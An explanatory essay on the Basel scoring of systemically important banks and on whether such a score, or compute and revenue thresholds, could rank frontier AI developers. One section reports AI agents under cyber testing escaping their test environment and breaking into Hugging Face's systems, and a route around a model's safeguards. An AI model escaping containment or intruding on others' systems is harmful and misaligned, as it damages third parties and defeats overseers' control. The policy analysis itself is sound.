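# Systemic-importance scoring of global banks as a template for ranking AI developers

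## How are global banks scored, and what does the score decide?

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank whose failure would damage the financial system and the economies of many countries. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and financial regulators, publishes a list of these banks. The November 2026 list has 29 banks. Regulators pick them mainly by a composite score that combines 13 measured quantities, and the same score determines how much extra capital each bank on the list must hold. The score is meant to measure systemic importance, which is how much damage a firm's failure would do to others, regardless of how likely the firm is to fail.

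### Why some banks get special treatment

The scheme grew out of the financial crisis. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt in September 2008, and the panic persuaded governments not to let other large banks fail. The US Treasury bought shares in Citigroup and several rivals, and the British government took majority control of Royal Bank of Scotland. The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009 as a direct response, according to Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The FSB named its first group of G-SIBs in November 2011. Since November 2012 it has also sorted them into bands with different capital requirements, according to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

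A second body, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, is responsible for the scoring method. Bank supervisors meet there to agree on minimum standards for bank regulation. The Committee scores the banks each year and sends its recommendations to the FSB, which decides the final list with national authorities. Those authorities then impose the requirements on the banks in their own countries.

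*Global systemically important banks*, chapter SCO40 of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's rulebook, is the main source for how the score works. It opens with two reasons for the system. One is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A bank's managers weigh the bank's own gains and losses when they choose how much risk to take, but they have little reason to count what its collapse would cost other banks, those banks' borrowers or the economy of a country where it does a lot of business. A level of risk that makes sense for the bank can therefore be too high for everyone else.

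The other part of the argument is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss. If creditors expect the government to rescue a bank, they lend to it at lower interest rates and watch it less closely. The bank can then take larger risks than its smaller competitors while paying less to borrow, which makes distress more likely. On this argument, a rescue costs more than taxpayers pay for it, because expecting another rescue distorts behaviour in the meantime.

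Because the damage crosses borders, the Committee concluded that the problem "requires a global minimum agreement". Its policies aim to make the failure of a G-SIB less likely, chiefly through more capital, and to make a failure less destructive. The score measures only the size of the damage, which corresponds to loss given default in credit risk, and leaves out the probability of failure.

### What carrying the score over to AI would involve

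Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available, might face a similar ranking. A law can identify them with a single-indicator threshold, which uses one quantity, such as annual revenue or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model). A composite score would instead combine several quantities, on the theory that no single one tracks the damage well enough.

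A regulator who wanted to copy the bank score would have to choose a sample of developers and a set of indicators, work out each developer's share of the sample total on every indicator, average the shares, and attach obligations to bands of the result. The arithmetic is easy to apply to AI developers, but the meaning of "failure" is harder to adapt. A bank fails when it cannot pay what it owes. An AI developer can do great damage while solvent, for instance if a model that thousands of businesses rely on stops working, or if someone steals it and puts it to harmful use. Some developers also release models with open weights, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which then stays in circulation whatever happens to the company. Extra equity, the main remedy in the bank scheme, absorbs financial losses, which may be a small part of the harm from an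 AI system.

### The sample and the thirteen indicators

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision scores banks on a handful of reported quantities instead of modelling each bank's contribution to systemic risk directly. It chose these quantities because they cover many sides of the problem and are relatively simple. In another version of the same chapter, the Committee said such models were at a very early stage, that there were doubts about how robust their results were, and that they might miss some of the ways a bank matters.

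Scoring starts with a sample of banks that stands in for the world's banking sector. A bank enters the sample in one of three ways:

- it is among the 75 largest banks in the world by total exposures, the measure of size that the Committee also uses for its leverage ratio;
- it was a G-SIB the year before, unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to leave it out;
- its national supervisor adds it on the basis of judgment.

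Each score covers a whole banking group, including its domestic and foreign subsidiaries, and measures the group's importance to the world economy. A bank that is indispensable to a small country may therefore score close to zero.

Every bank in the sample reports 13 indicators in five categories, and the Committee gives each category a weight of 20%. Size has a single indicator, which carries the full 20%. Each of the other categories splits its 20% among two, three or four indicators.

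| Category | Indicator | What it counts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (20%) | Total exposures | Assets plus commitments and other items off the balance sheet | 20% |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity (20%) | Cross-jurisdictional claims | What parties outside the home country owe the bank | 10% |
| | Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | What the bank owes parties outside the home country | 10% |
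| Interconnectedness (20%) | Intra-financial system assets | Loans to, and holdings in, other financial institutions | 6.67% |
| | Intra-financial system liabilities | What the bank owes other financial institutions | 6.67% |
| | Securities outstanding | Debt and shares that the bank has issued | 6.67% |
| Substitutability / financial institution infrastructure (20%) | Assets under custody | Securities that the bank keeps safe for clients | 6.67% |
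| | Payments activity | Payments that the bank makes over the year | 6.67% |
| | Underwritten transactions | New debt and share issues that the bank brings to market | 3.33% |
| | Trading volume | Securities that the bank buys and sells | 3.33% |
| Complexity (20%) | Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives | Face value of contracts agreed directly between two parties, off any exchange | 6.67% |
| | Level 3 assets | Assets with no observable market price, which the bank values by its own models | 6.67% |
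| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | Securities that the bank may sell before they mature | 6.67% |

Each category reflects one way a failing bank hurts others. When a very large bank fails, other banks cannot quickly take over its business, and confidence in them falls. Cross-border business spreads the losses to more countries and makes the failed bank harder to wind down, because authorities in those countries have to coordinate. Interconnectedness reflects the risk of contagion, because a bank that cannot pay its debts to other institutions weakens them.

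Despite the name, a high substitutability score means that a bank is hard to replace. If a bank that processes a large share of payments or holds a large share of the world's securities in custody shuts down, few competitors can offer its customers the same service at the same scale. The last category is complexity. A bank with a large volume of derivatives and hard-to-price assets takes longer and costs more to resolve if it fails.

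### The formula

For each indicator, the calculation is a share of the sample total:

indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample)

Multiplying by 10,000 expresses the share in basis points, or ten-thousandths. A bank that accounts for 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 basis points on size. Banks that don't report in euros first convert their amounts to euros at exchange rates the Committee publishes.

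Each category's score is the simple average of its indicator scores, except in substitutability, where custody and payments each count for a third, and underwriting and trading volume each count for a sixth. The overall score is the simple average of the five category scores, rounded to the nearest basis point.

A score is thus an average market share. A bank with 200 points has about 2% of the sample's activity, averaged over the five categories. Leaving aside a cap on one category, a bank alone in the sample would score 10,000, and the mean score is 10,000 divided by the number of banks, or about 133 points for a sample of 75. The threshold for becoming a G-SIB is 130 points, so the designation goes roughly to any bank with more than an average share of the sample's activity. Well under half the sample qualifies, because a few very large banks raise the mean.

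The Committee has made two main changes to the method since the first lists. In 2013 it capped the substitutability category at 500 points, after finding that the category influenced the results more than intended for banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. In July 2018 it agreed on the version now in force, which added an indicator for trading volume and counts the insurance subsidiaries of banking groups in six of the indicators, including total exposures. The underwriting indicator measures how much a bank contributes to the market for new securities, and the Committee added trading volume to cover the secondary market, where investors trade existing securities. Regulators first applied the revision to data for the end of 2021. The Committee now reviews the method every three years.

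### One bank's score, worked through

Anyone can reproduce a bank's score, because the bank's amounts and the sample totals they are divided by are both public. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision publishes the totals on *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, its web page on the yearly scoring exercise. The European Banking Authority's *End-2024 G-SII disclosure exercise* (2025) gives the amounts for European banks, using "G-SII", the European Union's term for a G-SIB. The table below shows the calculation for Société Générale, a French bank, with data for the end of 2024.

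The heading of the European table gives the unit as thousands of euros, but the amounts make sense only in millions, because otherwise one of the largest banks in Europe would have exposures of only €1.6 billion. The Committee publishes separate totals for trading in fixed income and trading in other securities, which the table adds together. The two totals are so close that treating them differently would barely change the result.

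| Indicator | Société Générale (€ billion) | Sample total (€ billion) | Score (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 1,616 | 112,282 | 144 |
| Cross-jurisdictional claims | 642 | 26,525 | 242 |
| Cross-jurisdictional liabilities | 580 | 21,778 | 266 |
| Intra-financial system assets | 287 | 11,305 | 254 |
| Intra-financial system liabilities | 255 | 11,117 | 230 |
| Securities outstanding | 288 | 20,204 | 142 |
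| Assets under custody | 2,855 | 227,864 | 125 |
| Payments activity | 38,236 | 3,448,906 | 111 |
| Underwritten transactions | 134 | 9,105 | 148 |
| Trading volume | 3,802 | 493,546 | 77 |
| OTC derivatives | 19,059 | 715,872 | 266 |
| Level 3 assets | 25.8 | 756 | 341 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 110.9 | 4,445 | 250 |

Société Générale scores 144 points for size. Its two cross-border indicators average 254, the three for interconnectedness 209, and the three for complexity 285. Its substitutability score is 116, the sum of a third of 125, a third of 111, a sixth of 148 and a sixth of 77. The five categories average 201.7, which rounds to 202 and places the bank in the lowest band of G-SIBs, from 130 to 229. The FSB put it in that band on its 2025 list, which used data from the same year.

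The bank would have passed by 14 points on size alone. Derivatives, hard-to-price assets and foreign business account for most of the rest of its margin. UniCredit, an Italian bank in the same European table, scores above 130 on cross-border activity (199) and interconnectedness (149), but below 130 on size (79), complexity (80) and substitutability (34). Its average is 108, so it is not a G-SIB.

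The categories have equal weights, but a euro adds more to a bank's score under some indicators than others. The sample holds €112 trillion of total exposures and only €756 billion of Level 3 assets. An extra €1 billion of Level 3 assets therefore adds about 0.9 points to a bank's overall score, while an extra €1 billion of total exposures adds less than 0.02, even though total exposures carry three times the weight of Level 3 assets. This may help explain why the Financial Stability Board reported for both 2025 and 2026 that complexity moved scores more than any other category.

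The denominators used to calculate scores also change. Total exposures across the sample rose 7.7% during 2024, from €104.3 trillion to €112.3 trillion, although part of that may reflect exchange rates and changes in the sample of banks. The exposures of 27 European institutions grew by 3.4% over the same year, according to the European Banking Authority's *The EBA updates data used for the identification of global systemically important*. A bank that grew at that rate would have lost points on size because the sample total grew faster.

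### Cutoff, buckets and surcharges

A score of 130 makes a bank a G-SIB. Above that line the Committee divides the scale into buckets, bands of 100 points whose members all face the same capital surcharge. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, and the bank must meet it with common equity, the shareholders' money that takes losses before any creditor does. (Regulators abbreviate the top grade of this capital to CET1.)

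| Bucket | Score (basis points) | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |

A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another €2.5 billion of equity for each step of half a percentage point in the surcharge. A bank with 130 points has the same surcharge as one with 229, but a bank with 230 has a surcharge half a percentage point higher. Société Générale would move into bucket 2 if all the amounts used in its score grew by about 14% while every other bank's stayed the same.

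The Committee set the cutoff and the width of the buckets using data for the end of 2012 and has kept them since. The totals by which it divides banks' figures change from year to year. The surcharge is meant to give banks a reason to become less systemically important, so the Committee publishes the totals, the thresholds and the banks' own figures to let each bank see in advance how a change in its business would affect its score.

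Regulators keep the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further, Portfolio explains. The surcharge rises by one percentage point from bucket 4 to bucket 5, twice the usual step, so the bank closest to bucket 5 faces the largest increase if it grows into it. A bank that did enter would still have a reason not to grow, because the Committee's rules provide for further buckets above, equally wide and with higher surcharges.

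These figures are minimums. In the United States, federal rules published in the eCFR set a bank's surcharge at the higher of two results. One comes from the Basel method, with the same bands and percentages, and the other from a method that uses coefficients fixed in advance. An American bank in bucket 4 may therefore face a surcharge well over 2.5%.

Many of the requirements for G-SIBs apply to every bank on the list, whatever its bucket. Each must hold enough debt and equity that authorities can write down or convert if it fails (total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC), and each needs a plan for being wound down (a "living will"). Supervisors also expect more of their risk management, internal controls and ability to compile data on their own risks. The cutoff score of 130 determines whether a bank faces the G-SIB requirements at all, and the bucket determines the size of its capital surcharge.

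### How much room supervisors have to disagree

Supervisors can override the published score. They may add a bank that scores below 130 to the list, or place a bank in a different bucket than its score implies. The Basel Committee has attached conditions to this power and expects authorities to use it only in exceptional cases.

A supervisor who proposes moving a bank to a different bucket must rely on evidence about the damage its failure would cause. The supervisor may not propose a lower bucket because the bank is well run, or a higher one because it is reckless, since both concern the likelihood of failure. Nor may anyone argue that a country's banks matter less because it has good laws for winding them down. A national supervisor can still demand more capital, outside the scoring exercise, from a bank that lacks a credible plan for its own failure. Evidence about the damage may come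 from ancillary indicators, which banks report alongside the 13 but which do not enter the formula, or from facts that are hard to measure, such as a major restructuring of the bank's operations. The authority must document its case so that others can verify it.

Authorities collect the data, apply the formula mechanically, and only then propose changes to individual results. The Committee turns the proposals into recommendations, and the FSB and national authorities decide. A proposal must make a material difference to the bank's treatment, for example by changing its surcharge, so a change of a few points that leaves the bank in the same bucket does not qualify.

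The burden of proof also depends on which authority is making the argument. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to argue for a lower surcharge than for a higher one, because it might want to spare a national champion. Foreign authorities need a stronger justification when they argue for a higher surcharge. The Committee's stated reason is that it sets only minimum standards. The rule requires each side to give a stronger justification for the outcome that would suit it best, and it would be worth keeping in any scheme where governments rank companies from their own and rival countries.

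### The list of November 2026

The FSB published its latest list of 29 banks on 25 November 2026, using data for the end of 2025. As Gandel (2026) reported for Reuters, the membership has not changed since 2023, when Bank of Communications of China joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left.

| Bucket | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
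| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Groupe Crédit Agricole, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, Deutsche Bank, Groupe BPCE, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

Eight of the banks are American, five Chinese and four French. More than half are in the lowest bucket, including Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, although neither is among the largest lenders. They mainly hold securities for other institutions, a business that a ranking by balance sheet alone would largely miss.

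Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from bucket 2 to 3, and Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG) moved down from 2 to 1. The FSB attributed these moves mainly to changes in the banks' activities, with complexity as the strongest influence, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

Banks are given time to meet a higher surcharge, but a lower one can apply at once unless the national authority delays it. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to meet its new, higher requirement, two years after the date of the balance sheet used to calculate it. MUFG's requirement may fall more than a year before then.

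BNP Paribas's surcharge will rise from 1.5% to 2%, but France also imposes a separate buffer on banks that matter to its own economy, and only the higher of the two counts. For BNP Paribas the domestic buffer will be 1.75% from January 2027 and 2% from January 2028, according to Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026). The bank will therefore already need the same amount of capital under the domestic rule when the new surcharge takes effect. The change does affect its minimum leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures regardless of how risky they are. If BNP Paribas stays in bucket 3 next year, that minimum will rise from 3.85% to 4.10% in January 2028. The bank's ratio was 4.44% at the end of September 2026.

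## Should a ranking measure the damage of a failure or its likelihood?

Lenders split the risk of a loan into the probability of default, which is the chance that the borrower stops paying, and the loss given default, which is how much the lender then loses. The bank score corresponds to the loss given default, so a well-run bank and a badly run one can have the same score. A regulator who copied the method would give a careful AI developer and a careless one the same rank if they did the same business at the same scale.

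### Why the bank score leaves out likelihood

A bank's capital requirement accounts for its riskiness separately from the score, because the surcharge and the minimum requirements for all banks are percentages of risk-weighted assets. The score is needed only to set how much more capital a bank should hold because its failure would harm others.

Including the probability of failure in the score would also be circular. Extra capital is meant to lower that probability, so a bank that raised capital would lower its score and could then shed some of that capital.

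The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses the score to measure the damage a bank's failure would cause, and the capital surcharge to make failure less likely. The Financial Stability Board leads the work on making failures less destructive.

### How damage becomes a capital requirement

A score does not by itself tell a regulator how much capital to demand. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015), a white paper by the American central bank, sets out one answer, the expected-impact method. It starts from the idea that a probability of failure that is acceptable in an ordinary bank may be far too high in a systemically important one. The method multiplies the two quantities:

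expected loss = damage if the bank fails × probability that it fails

Regulators then raise a G-SIB's capital until its expected loss equals that of a reference bank, a large bank that is not a G-SIB. Suppose the reference bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and its failure would cost the economy $100 billion. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year. A G-SIB whose failure would cost $400 billion has the same expected loss only if its chance of failing is a quarter as high, or 0.25%.

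To work out how much capital that takes, the Federal Reserve collected the returns of the 50 largest American banks from 1987 to 2014, measured against risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5% of them:

return (%) = 2.18 × ln(x) − 4.36

Here x is the percentage of cases with a return that bad or worse, and ln is the natural logarithm. On this curve, a bank loses 4.36% or more of its risk-weighted assets in 1% of years, and 7.38% or more in 0.25% of years. A bank that can absorb a loss of 4.36% before it fails thus has about a 1% chance of failing in a year. To bring that down to 0.25%, it needs about 3 percentage points more capital. The general formula is:

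surcharge = 2.18 × ln(G-SIB's damage ÷ reference bank's damage)

Each doubling of the damage adds about 1.5 percentage points of capital. The banks' starting capital doesn't affect this figure, because on this curve a given amount of extra capital always cuts the probability of failure by the same factor.

The choice of reference bank makes an enormous difference. JPMorgan Chase had an estimated score of 473 when the white paper came out. Depending on the reference bank, the formula gave it these surcharges:

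| Reference bank | Its score | JPMorgan Chase's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 3 | 9.6–12.4% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 23 | 5.7–7.4% |
| The highest-scoring American bank that was not a G-SIB | 51 | 4.2–5.5% |
| A hypothetical bank at the G-SIB cutoff | 130 | 2.5–3.2% |

The Federal Reserve chose the cutoff for this version of the score, partly because it matched the international standard. The ranges in the table reflect only statistical uncertainty about the slope of the curve. The data also contain few very large losses, because such losses are rare, government rescues prevented some during the financial crisis, and the final losses of failed banks are missing. However, later reforms may have made banks safer than their history suggests. The Federal Reserve assumed that these errors roughly cancelled out.

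The formula also treats a bank with twice the score as twice as damaging, so the ratios between scores must be right as well as the order of the firms. The Federal Reserve suspected that damage rises faster than the score, for instance because quickly selling a larger portfolio pushes prices down further.

The Federal Reserve also considered weighing the social costs of extra capital against its benefits, or setting the surcharge to cancel out the cheaper borrowing that banks get when creditors expect a rescue. Both approaches required more precise estimates for individual banks than anyone could make.

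Some in the industry reject the goal itself, including Nelson (2018) in *The Fed Designed the GSIB Surcharge to Achieve a Flawed Objective*. One limitation of the formula is that it equalises expected losses without accounting for whether another point of capital is worth its cost.

The Financial Services Forum (2025), a lobby group for large American banks, uses the expected-impact formula to argue for lower surcharges. It argues that TLAC, the loss-absorbing debt and equity that every G-SIB must hold, cuts the probability of a G-SIB's failure by 30% and the damage by 10%. Together these would reduce the expected loss by 37%, equivalent to about one percentage point of capital on the Federal Reserve's curve. AI developers could make a similar argument about their own safeguards if a ranking gave them credit for being unlikely to fail.

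### Three ways for an AI developer to fail

An AI developer's failure could mean that its service stops, that its models cause harm while the company stays in business, or that someone steals its models' weights (their learned parameters). Each would hurt different people, and a developer could rank high on one and low on another.

**The service stops.** Bankruptcy, a technical outage or a government order could cause this. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, an American frontier developer, launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably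 check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Schenck (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique and passes such requests to an older model. According to The Tech Portal, Mythos 5 remained limited to a few vetted American organisations.

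Anthropic stayed in business throughout the shutdown, and its accounts would not have shown that it was coming. The damage depended on how many customers relied on the models and how easily they could switch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the model was three days old and the company's other models still worked. The same order would probably have done much more harm to businesses that had spent a year building their operations around a model.

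The likelihood of such an order is hard to score because it depends on what a government decides. A regulator would have to estimate how likely its own government was to shut a developer down. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, another American developer, and that both restrictions ended through informal negotiations.

A stoppage can matter even when no model misbehaves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, disruption alone can cause people to lose control, even if no AI system gains it.

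**The models cause harm while the company stays solvent.** In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity capabilities of several models with reduced safeguards. AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on their own) escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

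OpenAI said the breach had not affected its own products, services or customer data. A research model that only OpenAI could use was mainly responsible for the breach. An indicator based on customers or revenue would have given that model no weight, since it had neither. The agents' abilities and the systems they could reach mattered instead.

Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said his company's agents already achieved results similar to those of the breach without the latest models, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). If he is right, a developer with somewhat weaker models could cause comparable harm by containing them badly.

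If someone stole a developer's model weights, the developer's service could carry on as before, at least for a while. The thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer could not switch the copy off. The damage would depend on the most capable model the developer stores, released or not. The likelihood of theft would depend on the developer's security and how much effort attackers are willing to make.

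A company with many customers and a mediocre model would therefore rank high for damage from a stoppage and low for damage from theft of its model. A company with a very capable model and hardly any customers would rank the opposite way. Averaging the two scores might put both companies in the middle, so a scorer should at least publish separate results for each kind of failure.

### Do damage and likelihood stay separate?

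Even for banks, the damage a failure would do and its likelihood are not fully independent. If the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is right about moral hazard, the banks whose failure would do the most damage may also be more likely to fail, because governments are afraid to let them.

One indicator used by American regulators could measure either the damage of a bank's failure or its likelihood. Their second scoring method replaces substitutability with a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, which is money from financial institutions and other large lenders that the bank must keep renewing. The Federal Reserve counts this reliance because a bank that loses the funding may have to sell assets quickly and spread its losses to others. But heavy reliance also makes a bank more vulnerable to a run.

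The current formula divides the funding by the bank's risk-weighted assets, so a small bank can score as high as a large one. The Federal Reserve's March proposal, *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), would use the absolute amount, which would bring the indicator closer to a measure of damage.

The overlap is probably much larger for AI developers, because a more capable model can raise both the damage of a failure and its likelihood. It can do more harm in the wrong hands, and it may be better at getting around controls and more attractive to thieves. Suppose a new model could do twice the damage of its predecessor and, with the same safeguards, is twice as likely to cause a serious incident. Its expected harm is four times as high, but a score that measures only damage doubles.

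Suppose a new model would do twice as much damage as the old one if it failed and, with unchanged safeguards, would be twice as likely to fail. The expected-impact method would require cutting that probability to a quarter, which is half the old model's probability. If a regulator saw the score double and required precautions that only halved the probability, the expected harm would still be twice that of the old model.

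The bank method largely avoids this problem because it assumes that the general capital rules give banks similar probabilities of failure before the surcharge applies. It also uses a curve, however uncertain, to estimate how much another percentage point of capital reduces the probability of failure. AI developers have no comparable starting point, and there is no long record of incidents from which to estimate how much another month of testing or a stricter test environment would reduce the danger.

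Safety practices mainly change how likely a failure is. A developer that contains its models better should have fewer incidents, but if its customers and its models' capabilities stayed the same, so would its score. Some precautions also limit damage. Anthropic says it tried to make ways around Fable 5's safeguards either narrow or very expensive to find, and used monitoring to detect and stop attacks quickly. The expense makes misuse less likely, while the narrowness and the monitoring limit the harm an attacker can do.

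The classification also depends on the definition of failure. Quick detection limits the damage if failure means that a model escapes from a test environment, but it makes failure less likely if failure means serious harm to another company. A scorer would have to choose a definition before deciding which safety measures, if any, should count.

### Whether to add a measure of riskiness

The main reason to score damage alone is that nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of a failure well. The Federal Reserve had 27 years of data on large banks and still struggled to estimate the rarest losses. For frontier developers, a scorer would have to rely on a few incidents and judgments about each company's safeguards.

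Judgments about how likely a failure is can differ sharply. Anthropic said that the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a general way around them. The US government still restricted the model three days after launch. If likelihood counted towards the score, regulators would have to settle disputes like this for every developer each year, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

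Counting incidents would also discourage developers from looking for problems and reporting them, because those that did would appear riskier than those that missed problems or kept quiet. And if a good safety record lowered a developer's score enough to exempt it from oversight, it would lose the supervision that helped produce that record.

The argument for including the likelihood of failure is that a score for damage alone doesn't reward developers for being careful. A developer could lower its score by serving fewer customers or building weaker models, but not by improving its security. Leaving out likelihood matters more when several developers have models of similar capability and reach, because their damage scores would be close and the quality of their safeguards might be the most important difference between them.

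Bank regulators can leave the likelihood of failure out of the score because they have other rules for it. Thomas describes recent American action on frontier AI as "episodic" and "reactive". Without regular safety requirements, an AI regulator that scored only damage would have no systematic way to deal with likelihood.

Adding riskiness as another category in the average would be a poor fix, because expected harm depends on the product of damage and riskiness. Suppose one developer scores 90 out of 100 for damage and 10 for riskiness, while another scores 50 for both. Both average 50, but if the scores are proportional to the real quantities, the second developer's expected harm is nearly three times as high (2,500 against 900).

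A better arrangement would use the damage score to decide which developers face the strictest oversight, and then assess their safety practices separately. Thomas's proposal makes a similar division without using a composite score. He wants an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Developers that met a threshold would have to join. The body's staff would audit their safety practices and could order extra testing for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. Models that a developer uses only internally would also have to pass safety evaluations, including models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

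## How well do compute and revenue thresholds pick out the developers that matter most?

Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois chose training compute to decide which AI developers should face the strictest rules, and the three states added annual revenue. A company can find both numbers in its own records. Lawmakers use them as stand-ins for the harm that a developer or its models could do, which is much harder to measure.

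### The triggers in law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) applies its compute threshold to individual models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold on other grounds, such as their number of users.

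California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to companies in two tiers, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so revenue matters only for companies that already meet the compute threshold. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

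The $500 million threshold applies to the gross revenue of the whole corporate group, so sales of phones or groceries count as much as sales of AI. A small laboratory controlled by a large corporation is in the upper tier even if its own sales are very low.

New York has adopted the same two thresholds as California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different definitions, and the governor signed it that December. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced those definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The new definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, match California's almost word for word and take effect on 1 January 2027.

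Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its thresholds are "materially identical" to those of the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Being in the upper tier matters more in Illinois, because from 2028 large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

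| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million, for the upper tier | The company that trains the model |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million, for the upper tier | The company that trains the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million, for the upper tier | The company that trains the model |

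The European compute threshold is a tenth of the American one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

### How training compute misleads

Lawmakers chose compute because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The exact figure, 10²⁶, is a rough guess. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research has shown that models become dangerous at that amount of compute. The same figure appeared in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and its supporters mostly wanted to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

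Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gain at about 400% a year, without giving a range of uncertainty. If that means a fourfold or fivefold improvement, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take 2–2.5×10²⁵ the next, and would fall below even the European threshold of 10²⁵ within 17 to 20 months. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable new models. At the same time, it can catch models that are no longer remarkable, because each operation is getting cheaper and smaller companies can afford to cross the threshold.

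If all developers become more efficient at the same rate, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, but the order of the developers doesn't change. Compute misranks developers when the gains are uneven, as when one company keeps a better method secret. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and a rival uses 10²⁶ FLOP but a method four times as efficient. The rival's run is equivalent to 4×10²⁶ FLOP with the first developer's method, but a ranking by compute would still put the rival second.

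Distillation can also distort a ranking by compute. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The state laws count the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to an earlier model. Training a new model on another model's outputs doesn't clearly count as changing that earlier model, so the compute used to train the larger model may not count.

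The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. But the act's duties fell only on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, so a newcomer that distilled a rival's model for $10 million would have been exempt. The distillation clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies already above the $100 million threshold, and the 2026 amendment dropped it.

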